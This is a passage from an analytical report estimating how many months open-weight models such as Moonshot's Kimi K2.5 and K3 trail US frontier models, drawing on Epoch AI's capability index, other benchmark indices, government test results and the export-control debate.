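The result depends on which model counts as the leader. OpenAI also sold a stronger version, GPT-5.2 Pro, which was about 6.9 points ahead of K2.5. With that model as the leader, the same calculation gives a gap of 7.4 months.

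These figures are all less exact than they look. In August, Epoch AI gave K2.5 a range of 145.5 to 154.7, which taken alone would allow any delay from about two months to almost ten. But much of that range probably reflects uncertainty about the whole scale. In data from 1 September, Epoch listed GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no range, and K2.5 at 148.2, with a 90 per cent range of only 146.7 to 149.4. K2.5 was therefore probably weaker than GPT-5, but it may not have been stronger than o3.

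On Epoch's fitted line, the narrower range corresponds to a delay of 6.3 to 8.5 months. Real models also score above or below the line. Epoch's 90 per cent band for a new leading model included a score of 148.2 from late March to late August 2025, which widens the range to between five and ten months. Medo42's estimate of a year is longer still, but it came from private problems that the ECI does not cover.

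Before K2.5 came out, Epoch AI had estimated how far Chinese models lagged behind US ones. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the leading US model was at most one point better. Since 2023, the lag had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. K2.5 fit this pattern, with a lag close to the average. It was also the first Chinese model to score higher than o3, though only by about a point.

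The delay also grows each day until a better model appears. K2.5 was 5.7 months behind on the day it was released, by Epoch's one-point rule. No open-weight model had a higher ECI until Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April, and by then the delay had reached eight months.

Epoch AI separately estimated that open-weight models from January to May 2026 were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed models. At 14 points a year, 8 points would equal almost seven months. Epoch's four-month figure is lower because Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a higher central score, the average delay rose to six months.

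The four-month average was slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025. On this measure, the gap was not shrinking in the months starting around K2.5's release.

### Compared with the DeepSeek moment

Epoch's September data can be used to check whether K2.5 was closer to the frontier than R1 had been. The table below gives each model's gap as a range in months, from the first leading model it had not passed to the last one it had passed.

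| Model | Release | ECI | Points behind the leader | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 3 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 7 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 8 | 5.0–6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 | 4.4–5.3 |

On this scale, R1 was closer to the frontier than K2.5 was, in both points and months. The top of K2.5's range is 7.6 months rather than 9.4 because the September data include o3-pro, a stronger version of o3 that OpenAI released in June 2025.

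"Closer than ever" may still be true on the Artificial Analysis index. The best open-weight model scored 22 on that index in April 2025, when R1 was already available, so R1 cannot have scored higher. But Epoch rates R1 above the DeepSeek V3 model that scored 22. The Artificial Analysis index favors models that are good at agent tasks, which R1 was not built for, so it makes both the gap in early 2025 and K2.5's progress look much larger.

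Berger's comparison was about real use, where the case for K2.5 is stronger. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but developers did use K2.5 for a full day's coding, and Cursor built a commercial product on it. K2.5 could have been more useful than R1 and still further behind the leading models of its time, because those models had also become much more useful.

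### Private tests and everyday work

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimates may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Companies that keep their models closed also don't always release their best ones. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. A gap measured from release dates doesn't include such waits.

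The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a clear case of the first problem when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was as capable as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It scored 74 per cent to GPT-5.5's 81 on SWE-bench Verified, the public coding test, but 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

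CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. Its finding also agrees with Epoch's data, which give V4 Pro an ECI of 149.2, slightly below GPT-5's. The evidence for K2.5 is similar, but there is less of it. K2.5 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on public coding tests and was much further behind on Cursor's private one.

No index directly measures how useful a model is in daily work. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that K2.5 finished with $1,198 and GLM-5 with $4,432 on Vending-Bench 2, which simulates running a business over a long period. Yet K2.5 has the higher ECI. Someone who used the ECI to choose between them as an agent for long jobs would have been misled, at least if this test resembles their work.

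Cloutier and colleagues described the same problem with K3. It scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed the difference partly to Anthropic's software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

A model can also be useful without matching the best one. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to a Kimi model, and that its technology chief says quality is better and the cost is lower. For such work, a six-month lag matters much less than price, though the lag matters more for harder jobs, such as changing large existing programs.

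### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so when a strong Chinese model comes out, people ask whether the restrictions have failed. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, rejected that conclusion about K2.5 because Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia chips, so the model did not show that China could do without American hardware.

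A critic could reply to Heim that if the restrictions were meant to keep a Chinese company from building a model this good, they failed regardless of which chips it used. Mowshowitz put Heim's comment under the heading "Export Controls Are Working", but conceded that the controls worked less well than one would hope and blamed poor enforcement.

The amount of computing that went into K2.5 gives some support to their view. Epoch estimates it at 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The estimate matches a common rule of thumb, which allows six operations for each parameter in use and each token of training text:

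$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.8 \times 10^{24}$$

The 30 trillion tokens are the 15 trillion used to train K2 plus the 15 trillion that Moonshot added. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about eleven times as many as K2.5, though it labels that figure speculative. Moonshot evidently used far less computing power than OpenAI, which was the aim of the restrictions. But the restrictions may not be the reason, because Moonshot was also a much smaller company.

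The same comparison raises a harder question. Moonshot came within six to nine months of the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the computing, and Heim thought the important thing was to learn how such "fast followers" do it. He suggested four possible explanations:

- methods spreading from one company to another
- distillation
- misleading claims about performance
- buying ready-made practice environments for reinforcement learning

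There is some evidence for the first three explanations in K2.5's case. Its architecture closely follows DeepSeek V3's, which anyone could study. Anthropic later accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. K2.5 also did worse on several unfamiliar tests than its launch scores suggested, so Moonshot's progress may have been slower than it appeared. Moonshot has not disclosed whether it bought training environments, which is Heim's last explanation. Buying them can also contribute to the third, since Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can raise a public score by training in environments that closely resemble the benchmark.

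How Moonshot kept up matters for policy because chip restrictions hinder some approaches more than others. A company that copies methods or learns from a stronger model's answers needs less computing power than one that has to discover everything itself. If that is how Moonshot kept up, tighter chip limits might lengthen its delay behind US models but would not address the main reason the delay is short.

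After K3 came out in July, the argument turned to enforcement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and distilled Claude Fable to build K3, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* adds that the US government said the company had bought Nvidia's Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. Schwartz reported for The Information that the Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips.

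If true, these accusations fit Mowshowitz's view that the weakness is in enforcement. But they concern K3 and do not show that Moonshot obtained K2.5's chips illegally.

The best example on the other side is LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Meituan released in June and said it had trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022. Unlike K2.5, LongCat 2.0 shows that Chinese chips can train a very large model, though not that they can do so as cheaply or as well as Nvidia's.

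### How quickly the picture changed

K2.5's four-point deficit on the Artificial Analysis index lasted nine days, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Opus 4.6 scored 53, which widened the gap to six points. On 11 February, Z.ai released GLM-5, which scored 50 and replaced K2.5 as the best open-weight model on the index, according to AI World's *GLM-5 is the top performer Open Source model* (2026).

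Moonshot regained the lead on 20 April with K2.6, which scored 54. The best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). K2.6 also raised Moonshot's Elo score for office work from 1309 to 1520, which implies that it would beat K2.5 in 77 per cent of contests. But on 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 60 and widened the gap from three points to six. K2.5 then trailed the leader by 13 points, as much as the best open-weight model had a year earlier.

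The differences on hard tests were larger than the six-point gap. The three best open-weight models in late April scored between 4 and 12 per cent on CritPt, the set of unpublished physics problems, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench Hard, they scored between 43 and 46 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5.5.

All these index scores come from version 4.0. Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1, three points less than K2.6 had scored on version 4.0, although GLM-5.2's ECI is a point higher. Version 5, introduced in October, is the first to use mostly private data. This should make it harder for developers to raise their scores by training on similar questions, but it makes comparisons with January's scores even less meaningful.

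The choice of index can also change the delay in months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) scored every model on version 4.1 and counted the months back to the first proprietary model that had reached the same score. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 was the first to reach its score. On the ECI, the same method gives 6.9 months, because Gemini 3 Pro was the first to reach GLM-5.2's level. GLM-5.2 was nine points behind the leader on version 4.1, a larger gap in points than K2.5's on version 4.0.

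Public votes produced the smallest estimates of the gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Earlier editions calculated this percentage from Arena scores. If the 2026 edition did too, the lead was about 40 points on a score of around 1,500, and voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage, but votes are a poor guide to how well models handle long tasks.

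### Kimi K3

K3 drew a much stronger reaction in July than K2.5 had in January. Officials and American AI companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

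Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind, and his median guess was six. He thought the gap had shrunk in months but added that "the months are denser now", since the best models were improving faster. The ECI figures in the table above put the delay at four to five months, near the low end of his estimate. He also noted that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line, so people who had followed the trend had less reason to be surprised.

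K3's results varied greatly by skill. It came first in Arena's votes on website front ends, with 1,679 points against Claude Fable 5's 1,631. But it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder. The gap was also wide in hacking, where K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average and the best US models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

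Cloutier and colleagues explain the changing gap as a cycle in which a leading company moves ahead with an advance, such as reasoning or reliable agents, and other companies then work out how it was done and catch up. They calculate that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They date the start of the agent era to Claude Opus 4.5, which K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. On this account, K2.5 came out partway through a catch-up that K2.6 completed.

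The conclusion that open-weight models catch up in half the time with each era is based on only three eras, too few to establish such a rule. The result also depends on the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Matching the first model of an era also does not mean reaching the frontier, because the leading companies had released stronger models by then.

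### Where open-weight models stand now

Moonshot still makes one of the strongest open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* places Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 at the top, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

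A delay of 93 days, or about three months, is roughly half of K2.5's delay on the ECI. The two figures come from different calculations, so the actual improvement may be smaller or larger.

The gap did not keep shrinking in a straight line. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one benchmark and projected that the gap would reach zero around 3 December, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Doubleword, which sells access to open-weight models, presented its projected date partly as a joke and warned that a single benchmark gave an incomplete picture.

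The delay is longer for some skills than Raschka's overall figure. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI found a delay of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October, and a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.
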